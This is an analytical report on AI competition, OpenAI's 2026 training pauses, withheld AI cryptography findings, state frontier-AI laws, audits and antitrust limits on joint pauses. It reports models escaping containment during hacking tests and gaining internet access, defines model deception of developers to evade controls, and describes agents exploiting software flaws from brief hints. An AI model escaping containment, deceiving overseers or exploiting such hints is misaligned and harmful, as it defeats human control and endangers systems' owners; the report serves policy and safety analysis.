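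In March 2026, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* presented Anthropic's revision as part of a wider pattern. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, so the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics think its agreement leaves the military a lot of freedom. A refusal achieves less when a competitor is ready to take the contract. Anthropic remained popular, however, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days.

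### Less time for testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the process. Some testers had less than a week with the reasoning model o3. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. A few days later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company was building such tests to keep up with more frequent releases, and that experts would still do "deep dives". Automation is a reasonable way to speed up known tests, since a computer can repeat a thousand of them overnight. But it may miss a danger that nobody thought to test for, and people need time to find such dangers.

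The best evidence that a rival set a release deadline comes from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's executives wanted to launch it before Google's annual developer conference and gave staff nine days for safety tests. People familiar with the project said a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

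In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. It said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for users and models. That may be right, but the change looks bad because a model had reportedly failed the persuasion test.

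These accounts come mostly from unnamed people at one company, and nobody has published testing hours for each model. They are fairly good evidence that OpenAI spent less calendar time on testing in 2025 than in 2023, but much weaker evidence that its models became more dangerous as a result.

### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

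One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and use AI, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity rating was 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks, dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 percent if organisations carried on as they were, and at about 7 percent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

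The experts expected precautions to cut the risk from racing by more than half. They expected a smaller proportional drop for dangerous capabilities, from 21.5 to about 12 percent. They therefore seem to regard racing as relatively treatable. But the questionnaire did not specify the precautions, so some experts may have imagined a few company rules and others an international treaty.

The study also defines "catastrophe" broadly, including not only more than a million deaths but also a financial loss of over $100 billion, which is far more likely. When the experts each chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. The study is good evidence that many specialists take racing seriously, but it does not test whether any developer has lowered its standards.

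### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Paused model training | The intrusion at Hugging Face | Not stated |
| August 7 | Slowed development of Astra and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules | Tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Astra came out on September 3 |
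| August 18 | Paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | An unreleased model had reached outside systems during a hacking test | Not stated |
| September 20 | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet | 11 days |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required the company to slow down. The 2025 version is stricter than that, requiring OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI had not established that Astra was Critical, so slowing down may have been enough to comply.

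The August 18 pause seems to have been partial or brief. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) says it covered one planned run while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. Ten days after announcing the pause, OpenAI began training the model that later solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

The September pause was broader. If research takes half of OpenAI's compute, as it did in 2025, idling that half for 11 days would waste about $750 million of this year's $50 billion in compute spending. The real cost was probably much lower, because the pause covered only the most capable models and the chips could do other work. But a leading model may stay ahead for only a few weeks, so an 11-day pause still matters.

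OpenAI also changed its rules afterwards, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually look for ways out of their containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. These rules address weaknesses that the summer's incidents exposed, and OpenAI adopted them while competition was at least as intense as it had been in 2025.

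### Calls for everyone to slow down

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support an international system for slowing development. The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

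In September the warnings became more urgent. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying he did not believe any developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that by September 12 both Amodei and Altman had urged the industry to slow down, and OpenAI was delaying its plan to go public.

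OpenAI's conduct that month looked less cautious. It released Astra on September 3, while thousands of copies of a stronger model were working on Navier–Stokes because of a rumour about Anthropic. Pachocki published his warning on September 6, the day after those copies finished their proof.

Some commentators suspect that the companies have other motives for slowing down. The journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols argues that a slowdown could keep smaller American rivals from catching up and help OpenAI save money on research (cited in Tangermann, 2026, *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*). The writer Cory Doctorow thinks the industry and the press may have exaggerated how dangerous the recent hacks were.

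Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on how it worked. If only the most advanced companies had to slow down, their rivals would catch up. A rule that stopped everyone from building stronger models would keep the leaders ahead, and a licence that only large companies could afford might do the same. A slowdown would also save companies less money than it seems, because they have already committed, years in advance, to paying for much of their compute.

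OpenAI's delayed share sale is hard to interpret. Staying private spares the company from the demands of public shareholders, but companies also delay share sales because of their finances or market conditions. Anthropic also called for a slowdown, and sold about $81 billion of shares two months later.

Coxon gave up a job over the issue, which is better evidence of sincerity than a chief executive's speech. Many of the employees who signed the petition probably own shares in their companies and could lose money if development slowed. A warning can also be true even if a company benefits from it.

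Lobbying is a more useful test of what the companies want. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded to the September warnings by saying that technology companies often call for one thing in public and pay lobbyists to push for the opposite. A group partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had campaigned against Bores's run for Congress. OpenAI has since promised to work for international standards on when development should slow or stop. If its lobbyists oppose binding versions of those standards, Bores's suspicion will look much more justified.

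### Would a developer slow down alone?

Anthropic's revised policy closely follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. Under it, Anthropic promises more if its rivals are careful or far behind than if they are neither. The petition makes the same argument on behalf of employees at four competing companies.

OpenAI's pauses fit less well with the view that competition weakens safety practices, because no rival had agreed to stop at the same time. Anthropic has also said that it delayed part of a model's training to improve security. But OpenAI mostly stopped after its own models had got out of control, when carrying on could have led to lawsuits, new regulation or another break-in. A company can have selfish reasons to pause in that situation, whatever its rivals do. It has much less reason to stop for a danger that is still uncertain and would fall mainly on other people.

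Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, opposed a joint slowdown in September, saying that the United States could not pause because China would not. Antitrust law also limits what competing companies can agree to.

Companies may exaggerate the role of competition, because blaming reckless rivals for a broken promise is less embarrassing than admitting that the promise was too expensive. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". He thinks the companies could have had their voluntary commitments turned into law but instead spent years stalling regulation. Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic faces a collective action problem, but think it should push harder for regulation if it believes its own argument.

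Some causes of weak safety practices would remain without a race. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that competition for market share distorts how AI companies invest in research. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also points to overconfident founders and to firms that could not pay for the worst damage they might cause, two problems that a monopolist could have too.

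By reported accounts, the launch of GPT-4o shows the effect of competition most clearly, because a rival's event set the date and the date limited the testing. In most other cases, several things changed at once. Between 2024 and 2026, models became more dangerous, laws began to require published frameworks, and OpenAI had a series of serious incidents. Competition probably made developers less willing to promise burdensome precautions, and it shortened at least some tests, but OpenAI still added safeguards after things had gone wrong.

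OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed model, and no leading developer is known to have stopped frontier training on its own for that long.

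## When does secrecy make AI safer?

A developer can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, and publishing its methods shortens that lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case for secrecy in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when most leading laboratories still published freely. He considers openness about methods, safety work and capabilities separately because each affects a race differently. The table simplifies his argument.

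| What developers share | Speed of progress | Closeness of the race | Leader's room to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, such as code and scientific insights | Probably faster, since everyone can build on each result | Closer | Smaller |
| Safety work | Little change, unless it also makes models more capable | Little change, with the same exception | Larger, since adding a known safeguard takes less time |
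| Capabilities, such as test scores and forecasts | Possibly faster, if the news attracts investment | Possibly closer | Possibly smaller, though governments get more time to prepare |

Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and needs four months to make a powerful model safe. It can do that work and still release first. If publishing its methods cuts the lead to three months, a rival that skips the safety work will release a month before the leader. A safeguard that makes the model slower or weaker also uses up the lead.

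Publishing a method helps every competitor, including the careless ones. In 2022, DeepMind published a paper on Chinchilla, a model that beat an earlier DeepMind model four times its size. Both used about the same amount of compute, but Chinchilla learned from much more text. Anyone who read the paper could build a better model with the chips they already had. Nate Soares, who writes about the danger of advanced AI as So8res, was sorry that DeepMind published it. He praised the company for avoiding hype, which draws money and attention into the race, though he thought this restraint probably hurt DeepMind's own position.

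Bostrom favours sharing safety work, because whoever builds the first very powerful AI should have the best available safeguards. The exception is work that also reveals how to build stronger models. News about capabilities is harder to judge, because it helps governments prepare but can also spur rivals on. In the Armstrong model, knowing who is ahead can raise the risk of disaster.

Bostrom does not think faster progress is clearly bad. People alive today might benefit if AI cured diseases sooner, but future generations have more at stake in whether AI goes well than in when it arrives. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself.

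A longer lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it for safety work. A company may instead use the extra months to get further ahead, and secrecy makes that hard for outsiders to detect. Li Gan's model also favors openness, since developers in it slow down when all of them publish immediately. But that result depends on complete openness, and in practice a close rival can still get ahead by skipping tests, so Bostrom's argument probably fits current conditions better.

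### Three sets of cryptography findings

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in it, and companies published some of these findings and withheld others.

| Findings | Effect on encryption in use | What the public received | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | None | A detailed account | The designers of one algorithm confirmed its flaw |
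| Anthropic, November | No practical effect | The main papers and proofs | A group of independent cryptographers |
| Anthropic and OpenAI separately, announced in December | Weakens some of it | A general warning | The US government |

The July findings show how publication can help remove a flawed algorithm before anyone depends on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes weaknesses in two algorithms. Neither weakness put working systems at risk. One of the algorithms, HAWK, was a candidate for a future standard and had survived two years of expert review, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026). Its designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the algorithm.

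In November Anthropic had theoretical results about "post-quantum" cryptography, the newer algorithms that should withstand future quantum computers. It sent drafts to outside cryptographers on November 16, and also to the US government, then published on November 30. The cryptographers' response, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), came out the same day. It concludes that the results fall far short of compromising current standards and welcomes research of this kind, with responsible disclosure.

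Anthropic and OpenAI treated the third set very differently. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected standards, and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

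The case for withholding these methods is strong because replacing encryption is slow. The US National Security Agency warns that some devices may be impossible to update after purchase. It also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A published attack could therefore expose old messages as well as new ones. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), American government agencies have until 2035 to finish switching to post-quantum methods.

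A 90-day wait, like the one DeepMind's researchers gave OpenAI in 2023, would be too short here. A wait that began with the government's first announcement, on December 2, would end in early March 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their systems in the first half of that year, and they had originally planned to take several years.

### A warning without details

The government's announcements were confusing. In a joint statement, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release that day, the NSA told operators of classified systems to speed up their switch immediately, and called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat". Both statements can be true if the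 problem is serious but slow to develop, but a bank manager reading them could have come away either reassured or alarmed.

Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, endorsed the advice in Anthropic's two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that other experts urged calm and saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

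Many people confused the secret findings with the papers Anthropic had published two days earlier. On December 3 NIST (2026), the agency that sets civilian encryption standards, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but it was referring to Anthropic's published results. The companies did not explain until December 5 that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to the papers and did not affect those standards. The companies and agencies could have explained this on the first day, since it would hardly have helped an attacker when the government was already telling everyone to adopt the new standards.

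*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes how, without published details, people speculated about dire outcomes, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, worries in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and knock important systems offline.

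Outsiders could judge the decision only indirectly. The government and two rival companies agreed that there was no immediate danger. Both companies also brought their own upgrades forward by years, which is better evidence than a statement because it is expensive. But outsiders couldn't check how serious the weaknesses were, or whether the companies had reported them as promptly as they said. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep quiet, and would risk losing access to information if they spoke.

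### Why security experts distrust concealment

For more than a century, cryptographers have argued against relying on secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the whole system. Only the key, which its users can change, should need to be secret.

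Hall and colleagues accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack. Secrecy becomes a problem when it is the main protection, because it gives the owners false confidence and keeps away people who might have found the flaws and helped fix them. The chip in London's Oyster travel cards, for example, relied on a secret cipher. In 2008 its maker, NXP, asked a Dutch court to stop university researchers from publishing the chip's weaknesses. The court refused, finding that any damage to NXP came from selling a flawed chip.

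The evidence here comes mostly from decades of professional experience. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that much of it survives as folklore and institutional memory, so it is better support for a broad consensus than for any estimate of how much openness helps. They also cite the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's point that publishing code makes it safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs quickly.

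Most security researchers prefer coordinated disclosure, a private warning followed by publication, and few want to publish everything at once. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far given only the private warning. They also want everyone to replace the weak algorithms, so they are not relying on concealment alone.

The lesson from computer security also applies less well to training methods than to flaws, because publishing a flaw lets somebody fix it, but no patch can undo the publication of a method that makes dangerous models cheaper to build.

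The NSA may want to go much further than withholding one set of findings. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the agency was considering a requirement for security clearances and a first look at any significant code-breaking results from AI, citing two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Altman defended the government's right to decide who sees this work and when. Soghoian replied that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", so foreign companies would do the research instead.

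*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that others inside and outside the industry also think such controls would harm national security. Keeping one finding quiet while defenders prepare is much easier to justify than stopping the search for flaws, because companies that have stopped looking cannot warn anyone about the next one. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, a large part of the estimated American lead over Chinese models.

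### When a rumour is enough

The value of secrecy depends on how soon someone else can repeat the discovery. Suppose defenders need 12 months to replace a weak algorithm and start only when they hear of the problem. The figures below are illustrative.

| What the discoverer does | When attackers have the method | When defenders finish | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | Immediately | Month 12 | 12 |
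| Tells nobody, so defenders start only after the first attacks | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 |
| Warns people without details, and attackers work slowly from the hint | Month 9 | Month 12 | 3 |
| Warns people without details, and attackers work quickly from the hint | Month 1 | Month 12 | 11 |

Warning people without giving details is by far the best policy if attackers are slow. If they are fast, it is barely better than publishing everything, and it leaves outside experts with less information to help them respond.

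Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain open-source software, thinks AI has made attackers faster. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), he describes publicly posting a fix for a security flaw that August. About ten minutes later, automated probes for the flaw reached his website. He also found that his AI agents could locate the flaw if he told them roughly what it was about, and one of them built a working attack in under a minute. A leading closed model refused to examine the code, but an open-weight model from DeepSeek agreed.

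Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready works only if attackers need the details. Madhavapeddy argues that an odd question on a mailing list may now give an attacker's agent enough information to exploit a flaw. He cites an experiment with 15 known flaws, in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87 percent with a description of each flaw and 7 percent without one.

Madhavapeddy has good evidence that a brief description can reveal a software flaw, but weaker evidence that a vague rumour can. The descriptions in the experiment came from a public catalogue of flaws, and he already knew which program to examine. The probes arrived after he had posted the fix, so whoever sent them may have read it.

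A hint that something is wrong with "some of the cryptography" on the internet also leaves people far more to search than a hint about one program. But people kept finding ways to narrow the search. In October Birch pointed out that none of the hundreds of mathematical papers OpenAI had released were about cryptography. On November 25 Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the companies were withholding major cryptographic discoveries, according to a timeline in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

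Even the papers that Anthropic meant to publish leaked a little early. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on them, posted a scrambled version of one title on November 29, and someone had unscrambled it by the next morning.

The official advice gave people more information. The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, and outsiders studied the list for clues, although Matishak and Martin point out it did not call any of them broken. This problem is hard to avoid, because advice specific enough to show defenders what to replace also shows attackers where to look. A rumour can start a serious search without being accurate, as OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes showed.

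Secrecy therefore gains the most time when few others have models strong enough to repeat the work. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz warns that some discoveries by AI could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses with unreleased models, so their lead is probably longer than the three months that separate the best public closed and open-weight models. But that lead is unlikely to last the years that many organisations will need.

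### Telling safety from commerce

A company that withholds something for safety should be willing to show it to a regulator or an independent reviewer, set a date to reconsider the decision, and publish harmless details even when rivals would find them useful. A company protecting its competitive advantage has reason to avoid all three steps.

Anthropic and OpenAI told the government before the public, which disadvantaged them somewhat because the NSA then asked them to stop related research. This counts against a purely commercial motive. But the NSA is an awkward choice of reviewer, because a weakness that nobody else knows about is useful to an agency that breaks codes. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the findings. Independent cryptographers checked the November papers, but neither company has publicly named an independent reviewer for the secret findings.

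The companies could have withheld the attack method for security or for commercial advantage, because it is both dangerous and commercially valuable. Withholding the names of the affected standards gives them little advantage over rivals and has caused them a good deal of trouble, which suggests that they or the government did so for security.

The safety case for withholding the discovery dates is more doubtful. An attacker might learn from them which generation of models was strong enough to make the discoveries, but rivals would also learn how fast the companies' unreleased models are improving, and the public could check whether "promptly" was accurate. In July Anthropic disclosed more, reporting that its model worked for about 60 hours to find the flaw in HAWK. Still, leaving out the dates is much less suspicious than OpenAI's leaving the harmless prompts out of its October mathematics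 release.

The companies also passed up a chance to scoop each other. On November 23 they released rival proofs of the same theorem within hours of each other, but 12 days later they described their cryptography findings together, without claiming that either had been first.

Anthropic and OpenAI have done worst on setting an end date for their secrecy. Anthropic published its November papers two weeks after showing them to outsiders, but neither company has said when it will publish the secret findings or review the decision to withhold them. The government has a say in the timing, so it may be partly responsible. A date would not prove good motives, because Google DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers has an end date too, after six months. But without a date, secrecy can continue after the reasons for it are gone, as it did with the size of GPT-4. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced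 the weak cryptography in their own systems by the end of June 2027, but have not promised to reconsider even then.

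## What would ease the pressure or let outsiders check without exposing trade secrets?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company that cuts trade secrets out of a safety document to keep the full version for five years. The rule sets no date for publishing that version, but it preserves evidence that the state's attorney general could seek in a court case.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models operate nationwide. These laws limit how much a company can hide, but they don't change the rewards for secrecy or for being first. Agreements between rivals are meant to reduce competition, and protections for unpublished results are meant to reduce the fear of being scooped.

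### What the three state laws require

New York and Illinois copied California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so all three laws cover much the same developers. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table's New York column follows the amendment as introduced (New York State Senate, 2026), and its Illinois column mostly follows the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

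| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but the safety framework and audits start in January 2028 |
| What developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
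| Unreleased models | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | The same | The same |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | The same | The same |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle critical risks | None in the act | For staff who handle critical risks |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

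The definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in all three laws, matters more than the shorter deadline in New York and Illinois. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured. The only other incidents that count are harm already caused by a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. The deception must make a catastrophe materially more likely and happen outside a test meant to provoke it.

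The breach of Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 exposed spending totals and hurt nobody, so it would probably have fallen outside all three laws. If it had counted, a 72-hour deadline would have brought OpenAI's report forward by about 26 days, but the report would have gone to American state officials rather than to the Australian agency that ran the portal. A rule that covered every intrusion into someone else's computers and required the developer to tell the owner would have dealt with that case, but it would also have produced many trivial reports. New York could partly do this without a new law, because the act lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements.

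The fines are tiny for companies of this size. The hypothetical developer whose lead was worth $500 million a month would earn back a $1 million fine in about an hour and a half. Bad publicity from an attorney general's case might worry it more.

Congress could also override state laws. California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it. Illinois lets a developer follow a federal reporting system instead of the state's, but only if the federal system also requires independent audits.

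### Who may speak up

The California and Illinois protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They protect a safety tester who reports a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to fix it, if the tester has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial or that the company has broken the law. They may not cover an engineer who trains models and notices a missing safeguard, although California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation.

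Large developers in both states must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who used it a monthly update. In California, once an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The engrossed Illinois bill has no such rule. New York's legislators considered both audits and whistleblower protections, but the final act omits them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

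Neither state's new protections cover employees who talk to journalists. To be protected, the employees who told Axios that their companies' strongest internal models were unsafe would have had to take that worry to an official or a manager instead. This limit protects trade secrets, and it works well enough if the official understands the problem and acts on it.

### Telling a regulator in confidence

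Confidential reporting lets a company share a secret with the government without publishing it. All three laws use it for unreleased models, through the regular risk summaries that large developers send to the state. Developers must also explain in their public frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

A company has less to fear from a confidential report to a regulator than from a public one, because its rivals would not see it. The regulator could still notice if a developer had begun to rely on a much stronger model than the ones on sale.

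How much the regulator notices depends on what the summaries contain. The laws require a summary of whatever assessment the company has made, but set no standard questions like the 15 that Charnock and colleagues proposed. A developer in California may choose any reasonable schedule, whereas New York and Illinois must agree to any change. California's summaries go to an office that mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. New York is setting up a specialised office and charging developers for it, which seems a better way to get staff who can tell a thorough assessment from an empty one.

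Other companies can also learn from confidential reports. Since 1976 NASA has collected American pilots' reports of their own mistakes and near misses, removed the names and published the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots are hard to identify because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but there are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous account of an escaped model might identify the company. So far the states have promised only aggregated yearly summaries. A regulator could instead publish the technical lesson, such as which kind of safeguard failed, and leave out the circumstances.

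The hardest weakness to repair is that rivals still cannot see whether the others are holding back, which they need to be able to do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Audits, and who reads them

An auditor can check a company's claims without making its secrets public. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and the auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The state also gets the redacted version, so the auditor may know things that the regulator does not.

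The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own safety framework, so a company whose own rules are lenient can pass easily. Anthropic moved some protections from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the industry, so this kind of audit would no longer cover them.

The White House has arranged audits that start sooner but are not legally binding. They are part of an accord that six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, which Duball calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A committee of each company's board is to evaluate the internal and external auditors' findings. President Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*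 that, according to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting about compliance.

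The companies thus must hire their auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to check, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company writes its own standards, and the readers named in the accord are that company's own directors. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord.

Opinions of the accord differ mostly over how far to trust the companies. Rugaber and colleagues quote Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, who thinks it balances regulation against the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, is sceptical of trusting companies so much to police themselves after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants legal liability and regulation that would change the race. For now, the accord's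 main value may be practical, because companies that have hired an auditor and written standards will find it easier to comply with Illinois's law in 2028 and harder to argue that audits are impossible.

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has some influence over the result, whoever writes the rules. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with several hundred industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one, and the plants cut their pollution.

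Illinois has adopted part of this remedy. The bill forbids financial ties between a developer and its auditor, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year. Illinois already charges developers a fee to cover the cost of running the law, so it could pay auditors from a similar fee and assign them itself. An AI audit would be harder to recheck than a smoke reading, though, and few people are qualified to do the audit or the recheck.

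### Sharing warnings with rivals

The main channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement that allowed members to warn one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such a warning is very useful to the recipient and does the sender little harm, since the sender can describe how a model got out without revealing how it trained the model.

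Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer, notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the public knows very little about how the forum's members share information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether members exchange prompt warnings or only general advice. SpaceX and the Chinese developers are not members.

Felstead suggests that companies could also collaborate directly. They could test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, or pool compute for safety tests so that a company short of chips does not skip them. They could also build models together just to test safety methods. The boldest option is a joint pause.

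### The antitrust problem

A joint pause would remove the advantage a company gets from carrying on while a rival stops, but it is also the form of cooperation most likely to break the law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. American courts treat an agreement between competitors to produce less as illegal whatever its purpose, because cartels use such agreements to raise prices. Courts judge most other kinds of collaboration under the "rule of reason", which means weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

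In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer pause work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers, once notified, would pause similar work, and everyone would resume when adequate safeguards were in place. Felstead examines four ways to run this scheme.

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
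| Developers sign a contract with one another | Considerable, because a court could treat it as an agreement to cut output |
| Each developer signs up with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests could help persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
| A law requires it | None for developers that comply |

The two arrangements with the least legal risk are the one that depends on every company's goodwill and the one that depends on a legislature. The agreements that companies could realistically negotiate carry the most legal risk.

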